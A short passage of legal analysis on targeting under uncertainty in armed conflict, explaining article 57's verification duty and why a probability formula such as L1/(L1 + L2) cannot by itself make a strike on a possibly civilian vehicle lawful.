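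Even at 82%, almost one report in five could be of a civilian truck. If a drone or an optical satellite can get a closer view of the vehicles before they leave, a further check is feasible and article 57 requires it. Lawyers disagree about how much certainty an attacker needs when no further check is possible. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the certainty needed depends on the circumstances, including the military value of the target and the harm that a mistake would cause.

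That resembles the formula L1/(L1 + L2), but the formula alone can't make a strike lawful. If a commander judged the loss from sparing a real launcher to be four times the loss from hitting a civilian truck, the probability required to fire would fall to 20%, and the formula would favour firing at some objects that were probably civilian. The law requires the commander to verify the target first and, if there is still doubt about whether the people in it are civilians, to treat them as civilians.
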